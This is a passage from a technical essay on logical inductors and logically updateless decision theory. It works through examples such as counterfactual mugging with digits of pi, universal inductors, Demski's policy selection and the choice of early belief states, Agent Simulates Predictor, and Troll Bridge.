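The proof adds one trader to the firm. Suppose the designer wants the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to settle at 0.9. The extra trader buys (0.9 − price) shares each day, with a weight of 1 and no budget limit. Someone who gives the sentence a probability of 0.9 would expect each day's trade to gain the square of the gap between the price and 0.9. If the gap is 5 cents, the expected gain is a quarter of a cent a day.

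MarketMaker limits the whole firm's gains to $1 in every world, and the other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so the extra trader can never be more than $3 ahead. The price can therefore be 5 cents or more away from 0.9 on at most 1,200 days. A similar limit applies to any smaller gap, so the price converges to 0.9. The extra trader can lose at most $27, so the firm would still exploit the market if any efficient trader could. The result is therefore a logical inductor. The designer could have used 0.1 instead and still satisfied the criterion.

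The theorem is only about finite lists. Some distributions differ greatly from every inductor's limit when we compare them on all questions at once. For example, a distribution might be certain of one complete theory that no program can approach by revising its guesses, while every logical inductor gives that theory a limiting probability of 0.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as a model for their own, involves a similar arbitrary choice. Solomonoff's predictor gives each program that could have produced the data a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so the weights depend on which universal machine (one that can imitate any other) runs the programs. Suppose that machine B can imitate machine A using a 50-bit translation program. Every program for A then has a version for B that is 50 bits longer, so B gives any sequence of data at least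 2^(−50) times the weight that A does. However long the data, B's total prediction error, measured in bits of surprise, is at most 50 bits greater than A's.

Logical inductors share part of this guarantee. If we add symbols for bits of data to the language, and the theory contains nothing about them, the limiting price of any sequence is at least some constant times Solomonoff's weight for it. It isn't obvious that the same relation holds between two logical inductors. *Universal inductors*, which concerns a variant whose beliefs obey the laws of probability on every day, lists as an open question whether it always does. In Solomonoff's setting, further data can correct a bad start, but no theorem will ever correct a price of 0.1 for an independent sentence.

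### Sentences that make themselves true

An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so sentences about those prices make logical claims. Some resemble the liar paradox. For each day n, for example, there is a sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor, the nth sentence's price on day n approaches 50 cents, because traders would buy at a clearly lower price and sell at a clearly higher one.

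Now change "below" to "above". A high price makes the sentence true and a low price makes it false, so the traders' orders push the price away from 50 cents. Suppose that one trader buys 4 × (price − 0.5) shares:

| Price tried | Shares the trader buys | Price after MarketMaker's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 (a sale) | 0 |
| 0.20 | −1.2 (a sale) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 1 |
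| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The adjustment leaves prices of 0, 0.50 and 1 unchanged. The trader makes no money at any of them, so all three are acceptable, and MarketMaker uses whichever it finds first.

With more traders, the enumeration can decide. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day 30 is above 50 cents", and put the trader from the table in place 20, where it has almost no influence. If the high bidder is in place 1 and nobody else trades, the price on day 30 is 60 cents, so the sentence is true. If the low bidder is in place 1, the price is 20 cents and the sentence is false. (Each market has its own version of the sentence, about its own prices, so this doesn't conflict with the rule that all logical inductors agree about provable sentences in the limit.)

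In a series of such sentences, one for each day, a price of 60 cents can't keep recurring, because a sentence with that price is true and traders will learn to buy it. The prices eventually have to come close to 0, 50 cents or $1, but the criterion does not determine which.

An agent's beliefs about its own actions can be self-confirming. Suppose an agent will pay Omega exactly when its price for "I will pay" is above 50 cents on a certain day. Believing either "I will pay" or "I will not pay" then makes that belief true. The order in which the designer listed the traders, or in which MarketMaker tried the prices, can determine whether the agent pays.

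### Whether the differences wash out

For any single provable or refutable sentence, the differences caused by the order of traders disappear in the limit, but an agent acts on a finite day. Suppose that on day 7 of the two-trader example, someone offers the agent a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the sentence is true. By then MarketMaker's allowance is under 1 cent, so the price is close to 0.47 or 0.33, depending on the order. If the high bidder was first on the list, the agent expects to gain roughly 7 cents and buys. If the low bidder was first, it expects to lose roughly 7 cents and refuses. The order also affects an agent that chooses its whole policy from an early belief state, and later prices won't change that policy.

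Some decisions stay the same when the order of traders changes. In counterfactual mugging with a $100 payment and a $1,000 prize, paying is the better policy unless the agent assigns a probability above 10/11 to the side on which it has to pay, so prices of 0.47 and 0.33 both lead it to pay. The order matters most when the stakes on each side are close, or when the agent's early price is extreme.

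Waiting for the differences to disappear isn't a general solution, because no program can compute how long to wait. An agent could wait until the deductive process settles the question it cares about, but by then it no longer needs a probability.

Two logical inductors over the same theory can disagree by nearly 50 cents about some sentence every day, even at late dates. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat. Any logical inductor has liar sentences, the nth of which is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n, and the inductor's price for it that day is about 50 cents. A stronger inductor can have traders with enough time each day to calculate the first inductor's prices. On day n these traders can work out whether the nth sentence is true, so the stronger inductor prices it close to 0 or 1. The slower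 agent can therefore treat the sentence as a logical coin on a day when the faster agent already knows whether it is true. The gap on each sentence closes once the slower inductor catches up, but by then there is a new sentence.

The same example shows that a designer who is unsure which inductor to use can't always average them. For late enough days, the average price of the nth sentence is about 75 cents if it is true and about 25 cents if it is false. A trader can buy whenever the average is above 50 cents, sell whenever it is below, and make about 25 cents a share, so the average is not a logical inductor. In the comments on that post, Eisenstat asked whether averages of the limiting beliefs do better. Not all of them can be limits of logical inductors, because there are only countably many programs, and so countably many logical inductors, while two different limits have uncountably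 many weighted averages. A designer could instead put the traders from both lists into a single firm, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each list.

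## What it means not to update on logical facts

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's current beliefs can make one choice while those beliefs leave the trillionth digit of pi uncertain, and the opposite choice once they settle on its value. Counterfactual mugging produces this conflict when a digit of pi replaces Omega's coin.

### Omega uses a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss in counterfactual mugging with the parity of a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 if the trillionth digit is even and, if it is odd, gives the agent $1,000 provided it would have paid had the digit been even.

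Let q be the agent's probability that the digit is even, which is the case where it has to pay. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. A policy of paying is worth

1,000 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 1,000 − 1,100q dollars,

which is above zero when q is below 10/11, the same threshold as with an ordinary coin. Only the ratio of the prize to the payment matters, so Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, get the same threshold with $100 and $10. Nesov's original $10,000 prize raises it to 100/101.

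| State of the agent's beliefs | q | Average from paying |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the digit | 0.5 | +$450 |
| Fairly confident that it is even | 0.9 | +$10 |
| More confident that it is even | 0.95 | −$45 |
| Has computed it and found it even | 1 | −$100 |

An agent whose inductor still gives "even" a probability of about 1/2 favours paying. An updateful agent would refuse to pay after computing that the digit is even, so it gets nothing when the digit is odd.

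With a real coin, Omega can find out what the agent would have done by running the agent's program with the other result as its input. This is harder with a digit of pi, because the agent can compute the digit without any input. In Nesov's example, a program computes the 10,001st digit and pays only if it is odd. That digit is 5, so the program pays when Omega runs it normally, and Omega doesn't learn what it would do if the digit were even. Nesov's Omega finds the step where the program tests the digit, overwrites the result with "not odd", and runs the rest. The program doesn't pay, so Omega withholds the prize.

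A commenter objected that "what you would do if the digit were even" has no objective answer for an agent that computes the digit itself, because the result depends on how Omega makes the change. If Omega tells the agent the digit, there is an objective answer, because anyone can run the agent on that message. Another comment points out that an agent that finds "even" may be the copy Omega has edited, so it has the same ordinary reason to pay as an agent that suspects it is in Omega's simulation.

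### Knowing the digit and paying anyway

A logically updateless agent follows the policy that ranked best under an earlier belief state. The policy covers what the agent computes or proves as well as what it observes. As with the coin, an agent that is certain of the digit uses that certainty only to find which part of the policy applies.

The motive for not updating on logical facts comes from thinking about agents that build other agents. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and so agrees to pay, with a "smart" one, which finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and so refuses. If the stupid agent has to write a smart one, it will write one that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) had already drawn an uncomfortable conclusion from this kind of reasoning. A programmer who thinks today that a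 digit is equally likely to be even or odd wants the program to pay even when it faces a proof that the digit is even. By then, paying may seem to the program like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. The program would apparently have to keep its creator's logical prior forever.

Keeping the prior doesn't require staying ignorant. Suppose that, besides Omega, a bookmaker will give the agent $100 for naming the parity of the digit correctly and charge it $100 for getting it wrong. At even odds, an early belief state ranks the policies like this:

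| Policy | From Omega | From the bookmaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, bet on the result, pay Omega | $450 | $100 | $550 |
| Never compute, guess, pay Omega | $450 | $0 | $450 |
| Compute, bet on the result, refuse Omega | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The best policy uses the digit in one game and ignores it in the other. An agent that computed the digit and then erased it would also pay Omega, but it would have to guess the digit if the bookmaker came back. A logically updateless agent can remember the digit and use it later whenever its policy allows.

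MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent should never need to avoid information, because it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the hard part is deciding which future acts should depend on which information. An agent has to decide this using its early beliefs, and agents with different early beliefs will decide differently.

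Participants at the MIRI workshop sketched an agent that handles both games. It cares equally about two theories, Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of the two is inconsistent and so proves everything, which would normally make it useless for predicting what a choice leads to. The agent therefore estimates the consequences of a choice by sampling proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length. If short proofs are much likelier, the sample will contain few of the long proofs that derive a contradiction.

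If an agent like this ranks only its final acts, it still makes the mistake of accepting a direct bet on the digit without calculating it, because its two theories disagree about which answer is right. The workshop's remedy had the agent rank the programs it could run next. "Compute the digit and bet on the result" wins the bet under both theories, so the agent runs that program, and it can still pay Omega.

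### Instructions for a stronger reasoner

An agent facing ordinary coin tosses can write out its whole policy in advance. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, so the agent can list an act for each in a table and later only has to look up the right row. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant observes that in such models the agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be. We can treat the initial agent as the only one that makes decisions, with its later selves following the table.

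An agent that learns mathematics becomes a better reasoner over time, and its early self can't write a table with a row for every theorem or method it might discover. A row like "if the digit is even, pay" is easy to write. It is much harder to decide in advance what the agent should do if it finds a clever way to predict a rival's program, because nobody yet knows what that method is or how reliable it will be. The early agent therefore has to choose a complicated program to run instead of a table. Garrabrant argues that updatelessness about observations is easy because the agent hands control to a simple policy it understands, whereas a logically updateless agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. He sees this as the same kind of problem as a person directing a more powerful AI system.

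To avoid conflict between its earlier and later selves, the agent must be governed by something simple enough to follow at the start that it will still serve when it is much stronger. The workshop's agent, which chooses a program, also has this problem, because it can choose well only if its early beliefs about what each program will do are good.

Demski and colleagues also ask what a policy should respond to. Under ordinary uncertainty, a decision problem comes with a list of possible observations. What an agent learns by thinking is harder to list, because it includes half-finished inferences and changes of confidence as well as theorems. They therefore treat the agent's entire later belief state as the observation, so a policy assigns an act to each such state.

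An early logical inductor can't evaluate policies that depend on its later prices, because it prices only finitely many sentences each day. Suppose it prices 100 sentences today, each about 50 symbols long. A sentence that states tomorrow's price for all of them would have more than 5,000 symbols, so it isn't one of the 100. The agent needs probabilities for these long sentences because they describe the situations in which its policy will apply.

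### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows what an agent loses by acting on an inductor's current prices. In each round, the agent takes either $5 or $10. The agent knows a random bit, 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor does not know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

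| Taken if the bit is 0 | Taken if the bit is 1 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $5 | $55 |
| $5 | $10 | $57.50 |

The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1. An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes $10. If the bit is 0, there is no reward, so taking $5 would cost it $5. If the bit is 1, its choice does not change the predictor's prediction of what it would have done with a 0.

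In Garrabrant's formal version, the agent and the predictor each use a logical inductor. The bits are random, but the agent's deductive process receives them just as it receives theorems, and the predictor's receives them much later. The predictor also knows exactly what the agent would do if it received either value. Agents of this kind often learn by occasionally trying an unusual action, which doesn't help here because taking $5 after a 0 earns the agent $5 less in that round, and any benefit comes in other rounds, where the bit is 1. The agent therefore settles on taking $10 almost every time.

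Garrabrant calls this obstacle "no updatelessness for computations" and argues that the structure is common. Someone who readily says "I don't know" whenever they have no secret reveals that they have one by staying silent. To keep secrets, they have to be evasive even when they have nothing to hide, which has social drawbacks. Poker players have a similar reason to play weak hands the way they play strong ones.

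Before it learns the bit, the agent would like to commit to taking $5 after a 0, so it would rewrite its own decision rule if it could. Garrabrant counts this as a bad sign for the rule.

A Bayesian agent with enough computing power could solve the problem by going back to its prior, giving each value of the bit probability one half, and choosing the best row of the table. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose current beliefs do not come from conditioning a prior on what it has learned.

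### An inductor that has seen no theorems

Garrabrant designed *universal inductors* partly to supply such a starting point. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. A single program computes the sequence, one distribution per day. We can read the nth bit of a string as the truth value of the nth basic sentence in some list. The probabilities must form a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, which never lists theorems.

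Conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems of Peano arithmetic found so far gives a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of set theory gives an inductor over set theory. This separates what the agent believed at the start from what it has learned, as Bayesian updating does.

Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent on this basis, in two parts. The first part outputs a list of logical facts. The second part chooses a policy, which gives an act for every list the first might output. For each policy, the second part averages the payoff over the strings in which the agent chooses that policy, using the distribution before any conditioning on theorems. The agent then applies the policy with the highest average to the actual list.

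The agent fails at counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Suppose that the string starts with the binary digits of pi, and that Omega uses a much later digit. A short program prints all the digits of pi, and the limit of a universal inductor gives a positive probability to every string that some program prints. Let w be the probability it gives to the full expansion of pi. The strings that agree with pi on the first n digits have a total probability that falls towards w as n grows, so

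Pr(all later digits match pi, given that the first n do) = w / Pr(first n digits match pi)

approaches 1. If w is 0.001 and the strings that match pi for the first million digits have a total probability of 0.00101, the agent is already 99% sure of every later digit. That is well above 10/11, so if the digit is one on which it has to pay, it refuses.

Unlike a person, the agent has very little doubt about even a single distant digit of pi, because a program that prints pi with one digit changed also has to specify which digit to change. For a typical position near the trillionth, that takes about 40 extra bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of roughly a trillion.

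This agent learned the digits without being given the axioms of arithmetic. Garrabrant's explanation is that a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, but not about what computations output. Removing the theorems therefore doesn't restore the ignorance a logically updateless agent needs. An inductor does have that ignorance early on, before its traders have had time to work out the digits, but its beliefs then can be almost anything.

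### What Omega would have to change

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, argues that the universal inductor's behaviour may be an advantage. In its version of the game, the prize is $2 and the payment is $1. For digits where Omega gives the prize, the agent is nearly sure that Omega will never ask it for money, so it can adopt the policy of paying at almost no cost and collect $2. For digits where Omega asks for money, it adopts the policy of refusing and loses nothing. Over many digits, half of each kind, it averages $1 a game, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

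This works only if Omega looks at the policy the agent actually adopted. If Omega instead asks what the agent would have adopted had the digit been different from the start, it will conclude that the agent would have foreseen that digit too and refused, so the agent gets no prize.

To find out what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, Omega has to make the agent's reasoning produce a different digit. A universal inductor includes traders that calculate pi by every efficient method, including methods nobody has invented yet, encrypted calculations, random sampling, and programs that check themselves for tampering. A false digit would conflict with all of these, and each of them depends on other mathematics. The post argues that to lie consistently about one digit, Omega would have to lie about all of mathematics.

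Omega could change only the calculations it recognises. In the post's example, the true digit is 1, the value for which Omega gives the prize. One inductor relies on traders that calculate the digit in an obscure way, which Omega's edits miss. Even in Omega's altered version, this inductor remains confident that the digit is 1, adopts a policy of paying, and so earns the prize. A second inductor in the same game differs only in that its traders calculate the digit in a way that Omega does edit, so it concludes that the digit is 0, refuses to pay, and gets nothing.

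Demski and colleagues count a decision problem as fair only if the payoff depends on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. By this standard, an Omega that edits the agent's reasoning is unfair. Nobody can reasonably expect a policy to work in a version of the agent whose prior Omega has damaged. The objection is serious for any general rule about logical coins, but it has less force in games like Garrabrant's, where the bit comes from outside the agent and the predictor only needs to know how the agent would respond to a different bit.

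*Doubts about Updatelessness* also gives a case in which an agent does better by learning something before it chooses a policy. Omega will give the agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. The agent may first look at a helper bit. Both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they match 75% of the time. If the agent doesn't look, paying averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and sees a 1, paying averages 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying averages −$0.25, so it should refuse. An agent that looks therefore averages 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625.

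Looking at the helper bit helps only if Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines the main bit coming out differently. In that case, learning the helper bit can't hurt, because the agent could ignore it and choose the same policy. The post concludes that before choosing, an agent should learn everything that stays fixed in the predictor's calculation, and that these problems have more to do with influencing that calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

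### Whose ignorance counts

Even if Omega's method is clear and fair, the agent still needs a probability for the digit. Mathematics can't supply one, since each possible result has probability 1 in the situation where it is true. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* illustrates this with the first digit of 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits and starts with a 2. Omega asks for $10 if the first digit is even, and gives $9 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. Paying is the better policy when the probability of an even digit is below 9/19, about 0.474.

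| State of ignorance | Probability of an even first digit | Average from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd equally likely | 0.5 | −$0.50 |
| Digits 1 to 9 equally likely | 0.444 | +$0.56 |
| Benford's law | 0.391 | +$1.57 |
| Has calculated the digit | 1 | −$10 |

Benford's law says that a number drawn from a wide range of sizes starts with the digit d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), so low first digits are more common. The post uses this law to conclude that the agent should pay. Someone who has never heard of the law and assumes even odds would refuse, while someone who assumes the nine digits are equally likely would pay, though for a worse reason. None of the three knows the digit, but each knows something different about numbers in general.

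The agent's creator could settle the question, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* suggests, but then the agent's choices depend on what the creator happens to have learned. Suppose Omega uses the 50th decimal digit of pi, which is 0, and asks for money because it is even. A programmer who has memorised a hundred digits would build an agent that refuses, while one who has memorised ten would build an agent that pays. Both agents know the digit, and they may be equally good at mathematics.

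*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (Demski, 2017) tries replacing the prior with a series of similar problems. The agent follows whichever strategy would have earned the most on average over the problems so far. If the series repeats Nesov's mugging, with its $10,000 prize, on consecutive digits of pi, paying averages about $4,950 a problem because about half the digits are even. But if the designer uses only even digits, paying loses $100 every time, and the agent learns to refuse. Demski concluded that the choice of series plays much the same role as a prior.

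The comments on Demski's post contrast a logical prior that exists from the start with "un-updating", in which an agent removes from its present beliefs one fact it wants to pretend not to know. Un-updating avoids the worst early beliefs, but the agent has to decide how much else to remove. If the fact is a digit and the agent keeps the program that calculates it, it can quickly recover the digit. But if it removes everything that bears on the digit, it may be left with the crude beliefs it was trying to avoid.

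The choice matters more if Omega keeps coming back. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines Omega returning every week with the same offer about the same digit of pi, with $100 at stake on one side and $10,000 on the other. At even odds, "always pay" has a higher expected value than "never pay" however many weeks there are, because every week repeats the same stakes. An agent that keeps this early belief state will have paid $10,000 after a hundred weeks, and will go on paying. Demski expects readers who would pay every week over a coin toss to feel less sure when the offer depends on a digit of pi.

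## Letting an early belief state choose the policy

An agent that pays Omega every week over the same digit relies on one fixed early belief state. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed letting the early belief state advance as the agent thinks longer, while keeping it far behind the agent's current beliefs. On day n, the agent uses its beliefs from an earlier day, f(n), to choose a rule for acting on what it knows now. One of Demski's examples for f is the logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 uses its beliefs from day 6.

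### Choosing a program to read the later beliefs

The agent faces one decision problem a day. On day n it does the following:

1. It runs its logical inductor as far as day m = f(n).
2. It takes a finite list of policies. Each policy is a program that receives the belief state of day n and returns an act.
3. For each policy, it uses the beliefs of day m to estimate the average payoff, given that it adopts that policy.
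4. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate. On rare exploration days, it instead picks a policy from the list more or less at random.
5. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy it adopted, and does what the policy returns.

The policies can be very short because most of the reasoning goes into forming the later beliefs. "Take the act with the highest expected payoff", for example, only has to compare a few numbers, and an agent that always adopted it would be updateful. An early inductor can't assign probabilities to sentences describing its whole later belief state, but with short programs it only needs to estimate how well each one will do.

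An early inductor may not have prices for sentences that mention n, because n takes too long to write down. The agent therefore queries the inductor about the payoff on "a day whose early day is 6", which covers every day from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999. Demski argues that this loses little, since the program can check the actual day when it runs.

The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. If the agent adds a thousand policies and has only rough estimates of their value, the one that looks best is probably one it has overestimated. Traders can correct this by betting against all the policies near the top, but they need enough time to go through the list. Demski expected that some rate of growth would be slow enough but didn't work one out.

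Exploration deals with the other obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 ends badly. It would then always take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong.

If the agent explores at the last moment, though, it learns only what happens when its act surprises everyone. This is a problem because in many games the payoff depends on what others expect, as Demski pointed out in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*. In policy selection, the exploration only has to be unpredictable from the beliefs of day m. The agent could explore whenever a sentence such as "my price on day m is below 1 cent" is true, since the inductor's price for such sentences approaches 1 cent and it can't tell which of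 them are true. Anyone who runs the inductor past day m can check the sentence and find out which policy the agent has adopted.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent adopts a policy of paying if the inductor's price for "even" is still near one half on day m. It follows that policy on day n, when it may know that the digit is even.

### A weak predictor and a strong agent

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. An agent can take a large box alone or take both it and a small box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to leave the small one, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has much less computing power than the agent.

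| Agent's act | Predictor expected it to leave the small box | Predictor expected it to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the small box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An updateful agent can run the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the large box. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever it finds, so it takes both. The predictor can't repeat the agent's long calculations, but it can still predict this choice, because the argument for taking both is short and doesn't depend on the prediction. The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent would apparently have done better with less computing power.

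*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two cases in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic and the set theory ZFC, which is strong enough to prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

- The agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some length, and the predictor searches proofs in Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it proves that leaving the small box yields $1,000,000, and leaves it.
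- The agent searches Peano arithmetic with no limit, and the predictor searches ZFC up to some length. The agent can prove what the predictor does by running it, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can prove this in advance, so the large box is empty.

A comment on the post points out that in the second case the agent can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so taking both boxes may be reasonable.

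Demski's version doesn't use the two theories, because a logical inductor with enough time learns to trust a stronger theory's results. The predictor also runs an inductor, but stops it on some day before n. It fills the large box if the inductor's price for "the agent will leave the small box" is at least 95 cents.

Suppose the agent acts on day 1,000,000, the predictor stops on day 10,000, and the agent chooses its policy using its beliefs from day 1,000. Those beliefs can't include the predictor's price, which takes another 9,000 days to calculate, but they do reflect how earlier problems of the same kind turned out. In each of those, the predictor had time to repeat the agent's choice of policy and respond to it, even on exploration days. The early beliefs therefore give "leave the small box" an average of about $1,000,000 and "take both" about $1,000, so the agent adopts the policy of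 leaving the small box. By day 1,000,000 it knows that the large box is full and that it could get $1,001,000 by taking both, but it follows the policy and gets $1,000,000.

Exploring at the last moment would have taught the agent the opposite. An agent that usually takes both boxes, and occasionally leaves the small one without warning, finds the large box empty each time, so it learns that leaving the small box costs $1,000.

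With a 95% cutoff, the agent can add about $50 to its average by taking both boxes at random just under 5% of the time. Suppose the predictor instead fills the large box in proportion to its price on the agent leaving the small box. Each percentage point of doubt then costs the agent $10,000 on average, while taking both boxes that much more often earns only $10 from the small box, so the best policy is to leave the small box every time.

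*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* raises the objection that the predictor can foresee only agents that are simple enough, so the payoff depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. One reply there is that, over a long series of these problems, an inductor acting as the predictor would eventually learn any regular pattern in the agent's choices, whatever code produced them. This seems a good answer for the long run, but it doesn't cover an agent that meets the predictor only once.

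Before policy selection was proposed, Nesov (2012) suggested in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent should deliberately avoid foreseeing the prediction. In this version, the predictor fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will leave the small one. The agent starts with a limited search for a proof that the predictor will fill the large box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. Finding one would mean the predictor had proved something false, so if the agent's and predictor's proofs are sound, the search finds nothing. The agent then decides before it has time to run the predictor.

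Nesov left a full proof as an open problem, and Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. A policy-selection agent doesn't need to know this, because it chooses using early beliefs, which don't yet reflect anything that takes longer to work out. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that relies on short proof searches probably can't do the same. It would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have proved that the predictor is reliable, and there may be no time that satisfies both conditions. An inductor can come to trust the predictor from the predictor's record, without a proof.

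### Choosing how early is early

The most obvious rule for f is probably not the right one. Suppose an inductor's beliefs about the available policies are reasonable from day 500 onwards, and by day 10,000 it has worked out Omega's digit, which is even, and what the predictor will do. The table shows how three rules for f perform.

| Rule for f(n) | Early day when n is 1,000,000 | What the agent does that day | First day n with reasonable early beliefs |
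|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 500,000 | Refuses Omega and takes both boxes | 1,000 |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | Pays Omega and leaves the small box | 250,000 |
| log10 of n | 6 | Could do anything | 10^500 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the agent has to wait until day 10^500 for reasonable policies. The inductor may have sensible beliefs long before then, but the agent isn't yet using them to choose its policies. If the order of traders affects the inductor's prices until day 500, it can therefore affect the agent's policies until day 10^500.

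Sometimes no early day is suitable. If the inductor works out the digit by day 100, its beliefs before then are poor, and from then on the agent already knows the digit. Demski points out that a designer can always choose a slower f to cover easier digits, but the early beliefs will then be stranger and the wait longer.

If Omega uses the same digit every time, a growing f also determines when the agent stops paying. In the example above, the inductor has learned the digit by day 10,000. An agent using the square-root rule stops paying by day 100,000,000, and one using n/2 by day 20,000. If Omega keeps switching to digits that are too hard for the early beliefs to settle, the agent can keep paying forever.

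In another of Demski's examples, a creator reads an agent's code carefully and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent somewhat worse off, but never existing would be worse still. An agent that knows it exists has no reason to plant, so the policy has to come from beliefs that still leave open whether the creator ran the agent. If the designer supplies facts about the agent or its sensory data from the start, even a very early day may be too late to choose the policy.

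The theory of logical induction doesn't determine the right f. Demski's positive results describe what the agent's choices converge to, and they hold for many different functions. A designer also can't define f(n) as the first day with sensible beliefs. Demski admitted that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean, and no program can compute even how long each theorem's price takes to settle.

The designer has to supply f because the agent can't choose it on its own. If the agent chose f using its beliefs from day n, it would already know that the digit is even and that paying loses $100. It would then prefer an f that selects beliefs late enough to include this knowledge, and would refuse to pay. If it used earlier beliefs, someone would have to specify how early. The designer also has to supply the enumeration of traders, which affects the beliefs on each finite day, and f determines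 which day's beliefs choose the policy.

Demski acknowledges this, calling policy selection "just a dirty trick" that would depend in practice on a careful choice of f. More generally, he argues that we can ask from outside a decision problem what would happen if we put in a different agent, but an agent inside the problem can ask this only by going back to an earlier stage of its own reasoning. Each stage gives a different answer. Some give answers closer to what people expect, but Demski sees nothing that marks one of them as correct.

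Soto, who later worked on the problem with Demski, reports in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that their framework left what to update on as a "free parameter". In a comment on Demski's post, Soto argues that this is unavoidable. An agent that chooses its policy too early has learned too little, and one that chooses too late has learned too much. A general rule for when to stop learning would require already knowing which information the agent should use, and finding that out takes either luck or a great deal of thought, which is itself updating. This seems right about a rule that works for every problem, but it leaves open whether some rules work well on the problems an agent is likely to face, and Soto thinks designers have to look at those.

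Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, asked whether the agent could look for muggings and predictors at the start and commit as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would not be good enough to recognise them.

### More layers of early beliefs

In another comment, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that the agent run its inductor to day f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n), and then use the day f(n) beliefs to choose a policy for day n. Demski had considered this in *Predictable Exploration*, as a series of stages in which the agent decides how to decide. The extra stage could help if the beliefs of day f(n) already include something the agent should ignore, since the agent can use its beliefs from day f(f(n)) to choose a method that doesn't rely on it.

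The earliest layer then has the most power and the worst beliefs. With the logarithmic rule, an agent acting on day 10^1000 would use beliefs from day 1,000, under instructions from day 3. On day 1,000,000, the early day is 6, and the logarithm of 6 rounds down to 0, so there would be no earlier beliefs to use. Ngo offered the idea only for large enough n, and a faster-growing f gives less extreme numbers. With square roots, the two early days for day 1,000,000 would be 1,000 and 31.

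Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent from harmful knowledge but also let it make sillier decisions, and that someone still has to decide how fast f should grow. This seems to rule out layers as a way of avoiding the choice, though Soto accepts that they can help in particular cases.

Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which things to be updateless about. Choosing a policy from too early a belief state could be a serious error, because the agent might hand control to beings that people think don't exist, much as the flower-planting agent obeys a creator who might never have run it. Using a belief state that isn't early enough could also be serious, because the agent might miss opportunities to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

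### Failures that a better f would not fix

Demski also described a problem, Troll Bridge, that policy selection probably can't solve with any f. An agent gets $5 for staying put and $10 for crossing a bridge. If the agent crosses on an exploration day, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets $0. The best policy is to cross on ordinary days.

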